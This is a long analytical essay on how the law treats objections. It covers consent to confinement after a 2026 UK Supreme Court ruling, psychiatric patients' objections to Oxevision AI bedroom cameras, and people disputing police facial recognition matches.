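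The clearest precedent is *Mihailovs v Latvia*. Mr Mihailovs, whose wife was his guardian, spent years trying to leave a state care home. He then moved to a more open home and resisted a proposal to move him again, because he was satisfied there. The European Court of Human Rights found that he had been deprived of his liberty in the first home but not in the second, where it held that he had tacitly agreed to stay.

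An objection also bears on whether a person is confined. Overruling someone tends to produce arguments, distress, attempts to leave and sometimes force, and Sales and Simler treat these as clear signs of confinement. When a person doesn't object, there is usually no such conflict, and they count this as evidence against confinement. The 2014 majority had held that a lack of objection was never relevant.

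How strongly a person's silence suggests consent depends on why she is silent. If she understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object but doesn't, she may have tacitly consented. Compliance alone may be weak evidence of consent, especially if she is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection. If she can express a view but there is serious doubt about what it is, nobody should infer consent.

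The judgment treats people differently if they can't form or express any view. Sales and Simler held that someone who is catatonic after a stroke, for example, is not deprived of liberty, because she has no physical liberty to exercise and nobody is overriding her will. Such people therefore fall outside Article 5 without having consented. In 2014 Lord Neuberger had rejected the idea that conditions which deprive someone of liberty when she can and does object might not do so when she lacks the capacity to object.

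*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) points to a passage suggesting that, when an adult cannot express a view, the view of a guardian or other surrogate with authority to decide for him might sometimes stand in for his consent. None of the parties had argued for this. If courts adopt it, a daughter's agreement to her father's confinement could take it outside Article 5 and remove the independent check on whether she was right to agree.

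### Whether contentment can replace a safeguard

The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had urged the court not to do this. They argued that once professionals have found that a man can't decide about his care home, it makes no sense to say that he consents to being kept there. They also doubted that anyone could reliably tell who was content. Some people go along with staff out of fear, hide their distress or agree with whatever the last person suggested. Staff may also blame a resident's disability when he lashes out in protest at a locked door. The charities' strongest point was that a man reclassified as consenting lives under the same restrictions but loses his advocate and his route to court.

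The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity in court when nobody else can, warned of much the same loss. Craig Wells goes further in *The Discipline of Reasons* (2026), a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association. Wells says the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody is detained except by the law of the land.

Sales and Simler accepted that some people's wishes can be very hard to read. But they thought it arbitrary to ignore, for that reason, the wishes of everyone without capacity, and disrespectful to those who can make themselves understood. Repeated assessments can also upset people and families who are happy as they are. Residents keep other protections, including the best-interests duty, the right to respect for private life, and care reviews that councils are expected to hold at least once a year.

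They have a point about MIG. Whether a young woman likes living with her foster mother matters a great deal to her, and a legal system should take account of it. The other protections are a weaker answer, because many depend on somebody noticing a problem and raising it. Under the old scheme, when it worked, an outsider came whether or not anyone had complained. Now the people who run a home will often make the first judgment about whether a resident is content, and they would have to apply for authorisation if they decided the resident was not.

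HL's hospital would probably have described him as content. Sales and Simler distinguish his case on the grounds that staff had sedated him, kept his carers away and stood ready to detain him. But MEG also took tranquillisers, and staff would have brought her back if she had left. The judges concluded that neither sister had been deprived of her liberty. In the passages Kelly and colleagues quote, they reasoned that MEG's medication was not meant to stop her forming a view of her home and didn't seem to have done so. They left P's case open. The difference between HL and MEG may be real, but it depends on what a drug was meant to do and what it did, and the staff who give the drug are poorly placed to judge that impartially.

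Two weeks later, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) published guidance that tries to deal with this, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*. It lists attempts to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away as possible signs of objection. It also lists staff actions, such as restraining a person, hiding medicine in his food because he objects to taking it, or giving him sedatives that affect his ability to object. Compliance isn't automatically consent, and practitioners should ask how they know what the person understands and wants. That may take several visits and a thorough look through the care notes. If they are unsure whether he objects, or he seems content one day and not the next, they should refer the case to the local authority or the court.

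This is sensible advice, but the department also expects the number of authorisations to fall significantly in the long run. The ruling took effect immediately, and Kelly and colleagues note that nobody can appeal it to the European court, because it did not decide any individual's rights and so has no victim. A resident who thinks she has lost her protection would have to bring her own case, which is hard to do from a care home without an advocate.

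### Going to a judge first

In New York, an incapacitated patient's objection to a surrogate's decision stands until a court overrides it. Psychiatric patients in the state gained a similar protection earlier, in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), a case about patients whom hospitals had committed against their will and wanted to medicate. The state's highest court held that commitment doesn't by itself show that a patient can't make decisions about drugs. Outside an emergency, a judge must decide whether the patient has that capacity. If she does, the hospital can't force antipsychotic drugs on her for her own good. If she doesn't, the state must still show by clear and convincing evidence that the treatment is narrowly tailored, taking account of her interests, the side effects and any less intrusive alternative.

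Under the English safeguards, a court usually becomes involved only after the confinement has been authorised. An objection helps to show that a resident's confinement needs authorisation, which in a care home or hospital comes from the local authority. She can then challenge the authorisation in court, but she may be living behind a locked door in the meantime. The comparison with New York is rough, since the New York rules are about treatment and the English safeguards are about confinement. But New York's protection also depends on somebody noticing the objection. If a patient without capacity lies still and says nothing, her surrogate can generally consent without going to a judge.

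The United States has no national guardianship statute. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act in 2017, and Maine and Washington have enacted versions. Under the Act, a court may appoint a guardian only if there is clear and convincing evidence that an adult can't meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care. The evidence must show that this is because she can't take in and evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, even with support or technology. The court must also find that nothing less restrictive would meet her needs, and may give the guardian only the powers those needs require.

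The guardian must make the decision he reasonably believes the adult would make if she were able, based on her previous or current directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions. He decides by her best interests only if he can't work out what she would choose, or if her choice would unreasonably harm or endanger her. This gives her wishes more force than the English list, where they are one consideration among several. But this statute doesn't settle what to do when her previous and current preferences conflict, so it leaves the dispute between Dworkin and Jaworska unresolved.

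The uniform act also gives objections a procedural effect. A guardian who wants to move someone permanently into a nursing home or another place that restricts their ability to leave must have put the move in a plan filed with the court, get the court's authorisation, or give the adult and others at least 14 days' notice and receive no objection. Under the notice route, the move can go ahead if nobody objects, but only after they have had that time to respond. It is harder to say what would count as a realistic opportunity to object under the 2026 ruling, because a resident may never have known that anyone was asking.

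### The case against deciding for other people

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges all of these laws. It requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to use it. Legal capacity means the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises. English law ties that standing to mental capacity, so a person who fails the test for a decision loses the power to make it.

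The committee that monitors the treaty rejected this link in its first General Comment, in 2014. It considers that testing people's decision-making ability and then removing their legal capacity discriminates against disabled people. It therefore wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which somebody else decides for a person based on her supposed best interests, and to support her in making her own decisions instead. If nobody can tell what she wants after real efforts to find out, supporters should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. On this view, a guardian can't overrule her, and a finding that she lacks mental capacity doesn't weaken her objection.

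Some governments never accepted this. When Canada ratified the convention, it declared its understanding that Article 12 permits substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. That reading has some basis in the text, which calls for safeguards that are proportionate, time-limited and subject to independent review. Such detailed safeguards would seem unnecessary if nobody could ever override another person's decision, although the committee reads them as safeguards on support.

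Freeman and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, replied that the committee's position could cost disabled people other rights, including the rights to health and life. Someone with psychosis who refuses food because he thinks it is poisoned may need people to act against what he says. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued that the treaty's phrase "will and preferences" joins two things that can conflict. A person's will, in Szmukler's sense, is his fairly settled values and commitments, while a preference is what he wants at the moment. If a man has always wanted treatment when he became ill and now refuses it during an episode, overriding the refusal could respect his will.

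That is a good reply where there is evidence of a settled will. It is much weaker for someone who has had a profound disability since birth and whose present preferences may be the best guide to what she values. The committee's demand that people try harder to understand and support her seems right, even if one rejects its ban on ever deciding for her. "Best interests" is also so flexible a phrase that the people using it can usually find some benefit in what they already wanted to do.

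The 2026 ruling uses some of the same language about respecting disabled people's wishes, but the committee would give a resident's objection much more weight. Under the ruling, Article 5's procedures may not apply if she accepts her confinement. If she objects, they apply, but the authorities may still confine her after following them.

### A door that nobody argues with

The judgment deals with software only briefly. Sales and Simler say that carers can overuse or abuse measures such as electronic monitoring, even in someone's own home. They also say that locking a care home's doors to stop residents who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street is often a fairly limited restriction. Neither remark settles what happens when software does the monitoring or controls the lock.

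A care home might replace a carer who keeps the key with an automatic door that opens for staff but not for certain residents. Before, a woman who wanted to go out had to ask the carer, and he had to refuse her. He might write it down, or at least remember it when an assessor visited. Now she pushes the door, it stays shut, and she goes back to her chair. Nobody has argued with her or used force, and perhaps nobody knows she tried to leave. Because the ruling treats conflict as evidence of confinement, the automatic door could make the home look less like a place of detention, even though she is just as unable to leave.

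Her attempt still counts as a possible objection under the department's guidance, so the home needs a way to find out about it. The lock could help, because it can record every push, including those at three in the morning when the only carer on duty is upstairs. Recognising an objection in that data is a separate problem, and even an accurate log leaves some ambiguity. If a resident tries the door twenty times in her first week and never again, she may have settled in or given up. An advice note in Chambers and Partners' *Supreme Court judgment on deprivation of liberty* recommends particular care with people who have become institutionalised and with anyone afraid to say what they feel.

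Objections to cameras are harder to detect, because a resident can't push a camera away. If she doesn't know that a sensor in the ceiling is monitoring her, she has had no realistic opportunity to object, so her silence is no evidence that she accepts it. Somebody has to tell her about it in a way she can follow, and probably more than once if she forgets. Asking whether she is happy living in the home is not enough, because she may like her room and her neighbours and still hate being filmed. Staff using a form with one box for her attitude to her "living arrangements" would record her as content.

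## What happened when psychiatric patients objected to AI monitoring in their bedrooms?

Oxevision tracks a patient's movement, pulse and breathing, and its infrared camera can film her in the dark. It alerts staff if it detects activity that may mean trouble. Staff can also watch clear, identifiable live video of her at any time on handheld devices and wall monitors, according to Williamson's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026).

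The trusts had decent reasons for wanting the cameras. Nurses on psychiatric wards check on patients at set intervals, including at night. Oxford Health, which first put Oxevision in six rooms on a men's ward in 2017, acknowledged in its rules from that period, summarised by the Lampard Inquiry, that these checks can disturb patients' sleep and damage their relationship with staff. It hoped the camera would help people sleep, give them more privacy and shorten their stays. North East London's trust wanted a "safety net" between checks, and told staff that the system did not replace them. A nurse opening the door every hour is also an intrusion, and some patients may well prefer a camera, but each trust had to decide what to do about those who don't.

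### The rules at four trusts

In July 2026 the inquiry compared Essex with other trusts. Four of them gave only written evidence, and their rules differ a good deal.

| Trust and setting | Before the camera goes on | If the patient objects |
|---|---|---|
| North East London, bedrooms (2023 rules) | Patient opts in | Stays off, with a possible exception for risk |
| North East London, seclusion rooms (now) | On by default | Stays on |
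| Oxford Health, bedrooms | Patient opts in | Stays off, unless she lacks capacity and clinicians think the camera is in her best interests |
| Oxford Health, seclusion rooms | Staff ask for consent | Clinicians can override her on conditions, one of which is that she lacks capacity |
| East London, seclusion rooms | No standard process for consent | Goes off only if clinicians agree |
| South London and Maudsley, one seclusion room (2019 to 2022) | Signs and information sessions, but no request for consent | She could raise it with staff |

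The North East London trust changed its approach more than once. Under its first rules, staff would honour an objection "if clinically safe". Those rules came in with the cameras in its seclusion rooms, where staff confine a disturbed patient alone. By October 2023 the trust also had cameras in some ordinary bedrooms, and version 38 of the rules made "off" the default there. But the sentence on when staff could turn a camera on was missing a word. It allowed this "in response to identified and or with consent". If the missing word was "risk", staff who identified a risk could turn the camera on without consent.

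Version 38 also kept the cameras in seclusion rooms on at all times. On paper, secluded patients therefore lost their original chance to refuse, while patients in ordinary bedrooms gained a right to do so.

In 2025, when the trust was considering another four-year contract for Oxevision, its executives asked its Relational Care Faculty to review the system. The reviewers found too little evidence that it achieved its purpose. They worried about its safety, its effect on personal care and the further restriction it placed on vulnerable people. They recommended removing it from every bedroom and phasing it out of seclusion rooms and the suites where police bring people in a mental health crisis. The trust has now stopped using it on most wards. But in January 2026 an options paper recommended keeping it in the seclusion rooms and crisis suites, with tighter governance, and it is still on there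 by default. The reviewers had also doubted that patients were consenting freely, but patients' consent isn't required in the seclusion rooms.

The East London trust has Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, on 13 wards. Its director of nursing told the inquiry that secluded patients are often too unwell and distressed to discuss consent meaningfully, and that asking every time could delay monitoring and upset them further. This fairly describes a patient whom staff have just locked in, but it is a weaker reason for not asking her the next morning. A trust could let staff switch the camera on in an emergency, then require them to ask for consent once the patient was calmer and limit how long monitoring could continue if she refused.

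Seclusion is also where the medical case for a camera is probably strongest, because the patient is alone and may be too dangerous to approach. Oxford's conditions for overriding a patient's objection partly reflect this. But refusing physical checks counts towards those conditions, so a patient who won't let a nurse take her pulse helps to justify the camera. Staff could ask her which kind of monitoring she would mind less.

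The most extreme case in the written evidence is "Patient A", a woman with complex needs for whom the South London and Maudsley trust ran a separate unit, away from other patients. The unit had Oxevision cameras in every area from July 2019 until August 2022. Staff did not seek her consent. They decided to use the cameras under the best-interests rules of the Mental Capacity Act, so that they could check her vital signs with less risk to themselves. Protecting nurses is a good aim, but a best-interests decision is supposed to be about the patient's interests. The trust reported no problems with its use of the system. The inquiry's summary does not record what Patient A thought of it.

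### Miss B's request and Sophie Alderman's fear

Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust told the BBC in October 2025 that it always used Oxevision with "the consent of our patients", according to BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. This was wrong about Miss B, because the ombudsman found six months later that staff had not sought her consent or turned the camera off when she asked. The trust's rules may have improved by October 2025. Before one inquiry hearing, it disclosed "very substantial changes" to how it used the system, but so late that lawyers had less than three working days to read about them, as BBC News reported in *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*.

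The ombudsman awarded her £925, which is some recognition that her request mattered. But a complaint like this can only establish that staff should have listened, too late to get the camera turned off while the patient is still sleeping under it.

Some patients' illnesses make being monitored by camera much more distressing. Sophie Alderman, 27, feared being spied on and was deeply uncomfortable around cameras. She killed herself in August 2022 at a hospital in Rochford, Essex, where Oxevision was monitoring her. According to Hits Radio, her mother, Tammy Smith, said there was no clear record that Sophie had understood or consented to the camera, or that anyone had considered its effect on her. Smith believes the camera worsened her daughter's paranoia.

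On a ward with Oxevision, a patient who says that people are watching her in her bedroom may be describing the camera system, though elsewhere the same statement would ordinarily be a symptom. Clinicians who treat her objection as part of her illness could use it as evidence that she lacks capacity, and then use her lack of capacity to justify leaving the camera on. It would be better to count her fear as a reason against the camera, whatever caused the fear, because her distress is real and the camera is what she is afraid of.

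Patients may also not understand what they are agreeing to. Hat Porter, who gave evidence for the campaign group Stop Oxevision, told the inquiry that some wards relied on posters to explain the system and that the camera was promoted as an "optical sensor". Patients who don't object to a device described that way haven't thereby agreed to be filmed.

The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, is now also investigating (Weaver, *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms*, 2026). Stop Oxevision's lawyers had asked the office to examine whether the system lawfully collects, uses and keeps patients' data. The investigation might not give patients much more say, because consent is only one of the legal grounds on which a hospital can process personal data. A trust could satisfy the regulator and still film someone who has refused.

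### The deaths

Elise Sebastian, 16, died in April 2021 after staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at a unit in Colchester. She should have had one-to-one care. An inquest heard that the Oxevision alert for her room was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2025) summary of a BBC report. Recent inquests into the deaths of two other patients, Michael Nolan and Morgan Rose-Hart, also dealt with the system. The Essex deaths inquiry heard that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which draws on the Guardian's account.

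The system may not have caused any of the five deaths, since psychiatric wards look after people at high risk of suicide, some of whom would have died without cameras. The families' lawyers say that staff came to rely on the system instead of visiting patients, and then ignored, misunderstood or silenced its alerts. If so, a monitored patient could be worse off than an unmonitored one, because she has lost her privacy and perhaps some of the checks by staff as well.

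The usual argument for overriding a patient's objection is that the camera keeps her safe, but it can protect her only if a member of staff hears the alert and goes to look. A trust that leaves the camera on over her objection, and then lets staff mute the alerts, imposes the whole burden of monitoring on her and gives her very little of the benefit.

### How good is the evidence that it works?

The Lampard Inquiry asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess 45 papers on Oxevision and similar systems. They gave evidence on 23 July 2026. In their view, the research offers "only limited and cautious support" for using the system on mental health wards. The technology is feasible, but they found no strong independent evidence that it makes patients safer, that patients find it acceptable or that it saves money.

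Nobody has run a randomised trial of AI bedroom monitoring on psychiatric wards. The main studies compare wards before and after the cameras were installed, so other changes, such as in staffing, could explain the results. Several come from a single trust, Coventry and Warwickshire. One covered 31 patients in 12 bedrooms on a men's intensive care ward. Assaults dropped after installation, as did the use of fast-acting sedatives in response to assaults, but the drop in bedroom assaults, which bedroom cameras would be most likely to affect, was not statistically significant. Another study found fewer night-time falls on two dementia wards, a plausible result that the statisticians treated as an early signal that needs checking elsewhere.

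The most striking figure is a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms, from a 2024 study by Ndebele and colleagues, some of whom worked for the maker. On the wards with Oxevision, self-harm actually fell by 22%, and that fall was not statistically significant. On the comparison wards it rose. The researchers got 44% by dividing one change by the other. Working backwards from their two figures, self-harm on the comparison wards must have gone up by about 39%:

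0.78 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.56, or 44% lower.

Chua and colleagues objected in a later paper that this exaggerates the benefit. Dividing by the change in a comparison group is a respectable method, though, and would give the better figure if there were many wards on each side. As Donnelly explained, if self-harm were rising on many similar wards, a 22% fall would be more impressive than it looks. But there were only a few wards, nobody had assigned them at random, and nobody knows why self-harm rose on the ones without cameras. A few unusually ill patients could have caused the rise.

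Pooling the studies hasn't settled whether the monitoring reduces safety incidents. Kekic and colleagues combined incident reports from six trusts and described a "promising association" with fewer safety incidents. A journal had retracted the 2023 version of their analysis because its conflict-of-interest section did not say that some of them worked for the system's maker. They had listed the employer under their affiliations, but the journal hid those from its reviewers, and Kekic disagreed with the retraction. The 2026 version adds more data but doesn't formally test whether the studies are alike enough to combine.

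In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues, who are not part of that group, reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology in mental health care. They thought the results were too different to pool, and found insufficient evidence that the technology improved safety or reduced costs. The research firm SQW reached a similar conclusion in a rapid review for the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. SQW also said that much of the evidence came either from organisations with an interest in the systems or from campaigners against them.

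Oxevision's best-supported function is measuring vital signs. Its readings can match those that ward staff take, but only when the patient keeps still with enough skin visible. Tattoos can interfere, and the readings have been validated only for a specific range of skin tones. Accurate readings also don't establish that patients do better because of them.

Fiona Scolding, the manufacturer's barrister, made the strongest case for the research. She said that clinicians often rely on observational studies, that mental health wards have relatively few beds, which makes large studies hard, and that companies commonly fund research on their own products. She also suggested that it could be unethical to run a trial that withholds a treatment known to help. The statisticians agreed with several of these points, but the last one assumes that the treatment helps, which is what a trial would test. Donnelly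 thought a trial was possible, with consenting patients randomly assigned to a group with the camera or a group without it. That would give a patient with the capacity to decide a clearer chance to refuse than she now has in an East London seclusion room, where the trust uses the same unproven system as routine care.

This evidence doesn't show that Oxevision is ineffective, because studies this small could easily miss a modest benefit. But a trust needs more than a possible benefit to justify overriding a patient's refusal, at least in an ordinary bedroom, where a nurse can still knock on the door.

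### What a refusal costs the hospital

A trust saves less money when patients refuse the cameras. The economic studies assume that cameras reduce one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff, often an agency worker paid by the hour, stays with a single patient. For acute wards, Malcolm and colleagues assumed a 20% reduction, with a confidence interval that ran from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When they left one-to-one observation out of the model, the saving disappeared. In their study of psychiatric intensive care, leaving it out cut the estimated saving for an average ward from £72,000 a year to £1,140. The maker of the camera system funded both studies.

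It was also "jointly involved in the decision to publish" a later economic analysis by Buckley and colleagues, according to a statement in that paper. On 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians testified, the journal retracted the paper, citing unjustified assumptions, inconsistent data sources and a risk of bias. Buckley and colleagues agreed to the retraction.

Christodoulou confirmed at the hearing that the predicted savings shrink if patients decline to have the system on. Donnelly added that the effect on a trust's finances would depend on its contract, for example on whether it pays for a camera that is off. Those contracts may well be confidential. Williamson reports that one trust spent more than £2.4 million on Oxevision. Managers who have paid for a camera in every room, and promised savings on agency staff, have a reason to write consent rules that keep the cameras on.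 This could affect how a trust responds when a patient asks to have the camera turned off, even if everyone there is acting in good faith.

### The maker's case and the campaigners'

Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO, told the inquiry in October 2025 that Oxevision had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. She said it had prevented falls on a dementia ward and spared staff some paperwork. Some patients may well be alive because of an alert, but we can't tell how many from the total, because a nurse on a routine check might have found some of them in time. The total also leaves out incidents where the alert failed or nobody came.

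East London's trust argues instead that the camera can be the less restrictive option, because staff can take a secluded patient's pulse without going in, which may spare her a confrontation. This is an advantage for a patient who wants to be left alone, but the camera is the more restrictive option for one who fears it more than she fears a nurse. Staff can only find out which is true of a patient by asking her.

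Cozens accepted that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone". Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, Cozens replied, "Possibly, yes". The next day the Essex trust conceded that its staff and staff at other trusts might be misusing the system, according to NSUN, a network run by people who have used mental health services.

Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) argues that video surveillance has no place in safe or lawful care, and calls for its removal across the country, not just better consent rules. Removal would also take the camera away from a patient who wanted it, perhaps because it let her sleep. The campaigners would presumably reply that consent on a locked ward is rarely free enough to rely on, and North East London's own reviewers gave that view some support. The argument is serious on wards where staff control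 a patient's leave, medication and discharge, but it is less convincing when an informed patient asks for the system herself.

### Who can tell a trust to stop?

NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to mental health trusts about these systems in September 2023. After that letter, the East London trust reviewed its practice and decided that it was already complying with its own rules on seclusion. In 2025 NHS England published principles for using digital technology on mental health wards. It asked trusts to justify a system by the needs of the individual patient, respect their rights, involve them in the decision, and not let technology replace contact with staff. The Care Quality Commission, in its guidance on surveillance, expects providers to know what a camera is for, consider less intrusive alternatives, and deal properly with consent and privacy.

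Both leave each trust to decide whether to buy the cameras and to write its own procedure for patients who object. Oxford and East London can therefore run very different systems under the same national guidance, and a patient who moves between them can't expect the same objection to have the same effect.

Stop Oxevision, a group of current and former patients, complains that every national body has treated the problem as someone else's responsibility. By its account, NHS England followed up with trusts and referred ten of them to the Care Quality Commission only after the group had done its own review. The group has since published a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of work, listing the fee as "Immense". Patients' objections on the ward had so little effect that former patients had to spend years repeating them, first to regulators and then to a public inquiry.

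In October 2026 the inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, held a further hearing on whether to make interim recommendations before the final report. These would not be binding, but they would be hard to ignore. On 20 October Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked for Oxevision to be suspended across England. Brenda Campbell, representing other families and Stop Oxevision, asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and on wards. Lampard had said that she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). No such recommendation on Oxevision had appeared by early December, and trusts were still applying their own rules.

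## What happens when a person tells the police that the machine is wrong?

When the police stop someone after a computer match and he objects, his only complaint is usually that he isn't the person they want. That is either true or false, so the officer has to find out who he is, rather than balance his wishes against his safety. Psychiatric patients who ask staff to turn a camera off, by contrast, are seldom complaining that it has made a mistake.

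### How face matching works

Face-matching software converts measurements of a face into a list of numbers called a template. Two photographs of the same person should give similar templates, and photographs of two strangers should usually give less similar ones. The software then scores how alike two templates are. The score can't establish whether the faces belong to the same person, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system reports a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the system then misses more of the people the police are looking for.

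The threshold can also affect who suffers from the errors. London's Metropolitan Police relies on a 2023 evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, which Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues discuss in a commentary for the research project PROBabLE Futures. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in the tool's performance between the races and genders it tested, but lowering the threshold introduced racial bias.

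In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* describes the Met's process. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the system produces an alert and an officer assesses whether the match is "viable". If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the person's biometric template.

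A database search starts from a single photograph of an unknown suspect, often a still from security footage. The software returns the most similar faces from a large collection. If the culprit is not in the collection, everyone the software returns is the wrong person. Officers can also check a person's face using a phone. In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices, according to a post by the campaign group Privacy International (2026).

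### What a denial is worth

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system finds 9 of the 10 and also gives 10 false alerts. Only about one in every 10,000 innocent passers-by triggers a false alert, but if officers stop all 19 people the system flags, 10 of them are innocent. The chance that any one of the people stopped is innocent is therefore about 53%.

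Suppose that all the innocent people and 90% of the wanted people say the system is wrong. Suppose also that 90% of the innocent people can show valid identification in another name, but only 5% of the wanted people can.

| What the officer knows | Innocent people this fits | Wanted people this fits | Chance that the person is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gave an alert | 10 | 9 | 53% |
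| The person denies it | 10 | 8.1 | 55% |
| The person shows valid identification in another name | 9 | 0.45 | 95% |

A bare denial is weak evidence here too. An officer who hears only "that isn't me" has good reason to stay undecided, but if the person is holding out a driving licence, she has no excuse not to check it.

Relying on a single check is also risky. In the same example, one innocent person and 8.55 of the wanted people have no identification on them. If an officer treats a missing card as evidence, the innocent man's apparent chance of being innocent drops to about 10%, when perhaps he just left his wallet at home. Nobody in Britain has to carry identity papers, so if he has none, the officer should try something else, such as comparing his face carefully with the watchlist photograph, or asking for his name and date of birth and looking him up.

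### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of his later case. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

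According to Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, officers held Thompson for almost 30 minutes and repeatedly demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. The campaign group backed his case, and the court's summary doesn't mention the documents. If the group's account is right, Thompson had already given the officers the evidence that raises the chance of a mistake from 53% to 95% in the example.

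Brothers can look alike, so comparing his face with the photograph might not have helped. Officers who had read his documents could have asked whether he had any relatives who looked like him. Fingerprints might well have settled the matter in a minute, but a wrongly matched person can reasonably be reluctant to give more biometric data to the force that has just misidentified him. The threat meant that a man who had begun by disputing a match came close to being arrested for refusing one way of proving his point.

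Thompson later accepted an undisclosed sum from the Met in settlement, according to Oswald and colleagues.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, also challenged the revised policy on live facial recognition that the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that it left officers too much choice about where to use the technology, why, and against whom, but not that the technology itself was unlawful. If so, the policy would breach the rights to private life, expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights, because any interference with those rights must follow clear and foreseeable rules.

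On 21 April 2026 Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be present. It also has rules on who can go on a watchlist, and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment each time. The judges contrasted this with *Bridges*, a 2020 case in which the Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for having no clear criteria on whom to look for or where.

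The judgment is much narrower than the headlines about it suggest. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says it left questions unanswered because the claimants, Thompson and Carlo, framed their case narrowly. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and the court said the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool were not its concern. The court reached no general conclusion on racial discrimination because the claimants' lawyers had barely argued the point. No one disputed the National Physical Laboratory's methods.

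Oswald and colleagues also note from the judgment that the Met's recent watchlists contained between 10,000 and 17,000 names, and that some lists for different places were exactly the same size. The judges agreed that the matching sizes were hard to explain as coincidence, and that the police may have used one list twice. They couldn't pursue the point because the claimants hadn't formally pleaded it. They also left open whether it is effective policing to look for people in places they have no known connection to.

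For someone whom officers have just stopped, the biggest gap is that the case dealt with the policy as written. The court wasn't asked what an officer must do when someone tells her the match is wrong, how long she may hold him while she checks, or whether an alert alone gives her enough suspicion to arrest him. A policy can have very clear rules about where to put the van and still leave these decisions to the officer.

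Carlo called the judgment disappointing. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, she said an appeal would seek to limit live facial recognition to the most serious cases. The group has since been campaigning for support for that appeal.

### The case for the cameras

Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the force put facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. More than 470,000 people passed them and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, received a two-year prison sentence. The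 technology can also find missing people.

The Met also reports few errors. Its annual report on live facial recognition records 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and only ten false alerts, out of about 2,000 alerts and more than three million faces scanned. That is one false alert in 200, compared with more than half in the illustrative example. An officer scanning a crowd from memory or acting on a hunch would surely do worse. Most people the Met stops after an alert are probably on its list.

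The more reliable a system is, the less people believe someone it has misidentified. If only one alert in 200 is false, showing the same identification as before raises the chance that the alert is wrong to just 8%, and an officer might reasonably think the card is fake.

A better identity check can solve this problem. The 8% figure assumes that one wanted person in 20 could produce convincing identification in another name. If the officer confirms the card with its issuer, and only one wanted person in 1,000 could pass that check, the chance that someone who passes was wrongly flagged rises to about 82%. A force with very accurate software therefore needs to check objections more carefully than a force with poor software, because a glance at a driving licence is not enough to outweigh a more reliable alert.

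There are reasons for caution about the Met's numbers. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The force said this imbalance was not statistically significant, but whether it arose by chance depends partly on who walked past the cameras. Oswald and colleagues complain that nobody has published the systematic data needed to judge misidentification rates among ethnic minorities. The police routinely delete their watchlists after each operation, so outsiders can't tell how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

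Arrests are also an incomplete measure of benefit. Some of the 173 people in Croydon might have been easy to find at home. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which took part in the Thompson case, told the court that the average deployment positively identified a number of people equal to 0.06% of the watchlist. That is 6 people for a list of 10,000. The arrest totals don't show whether the same officers could have caught more people some other way.

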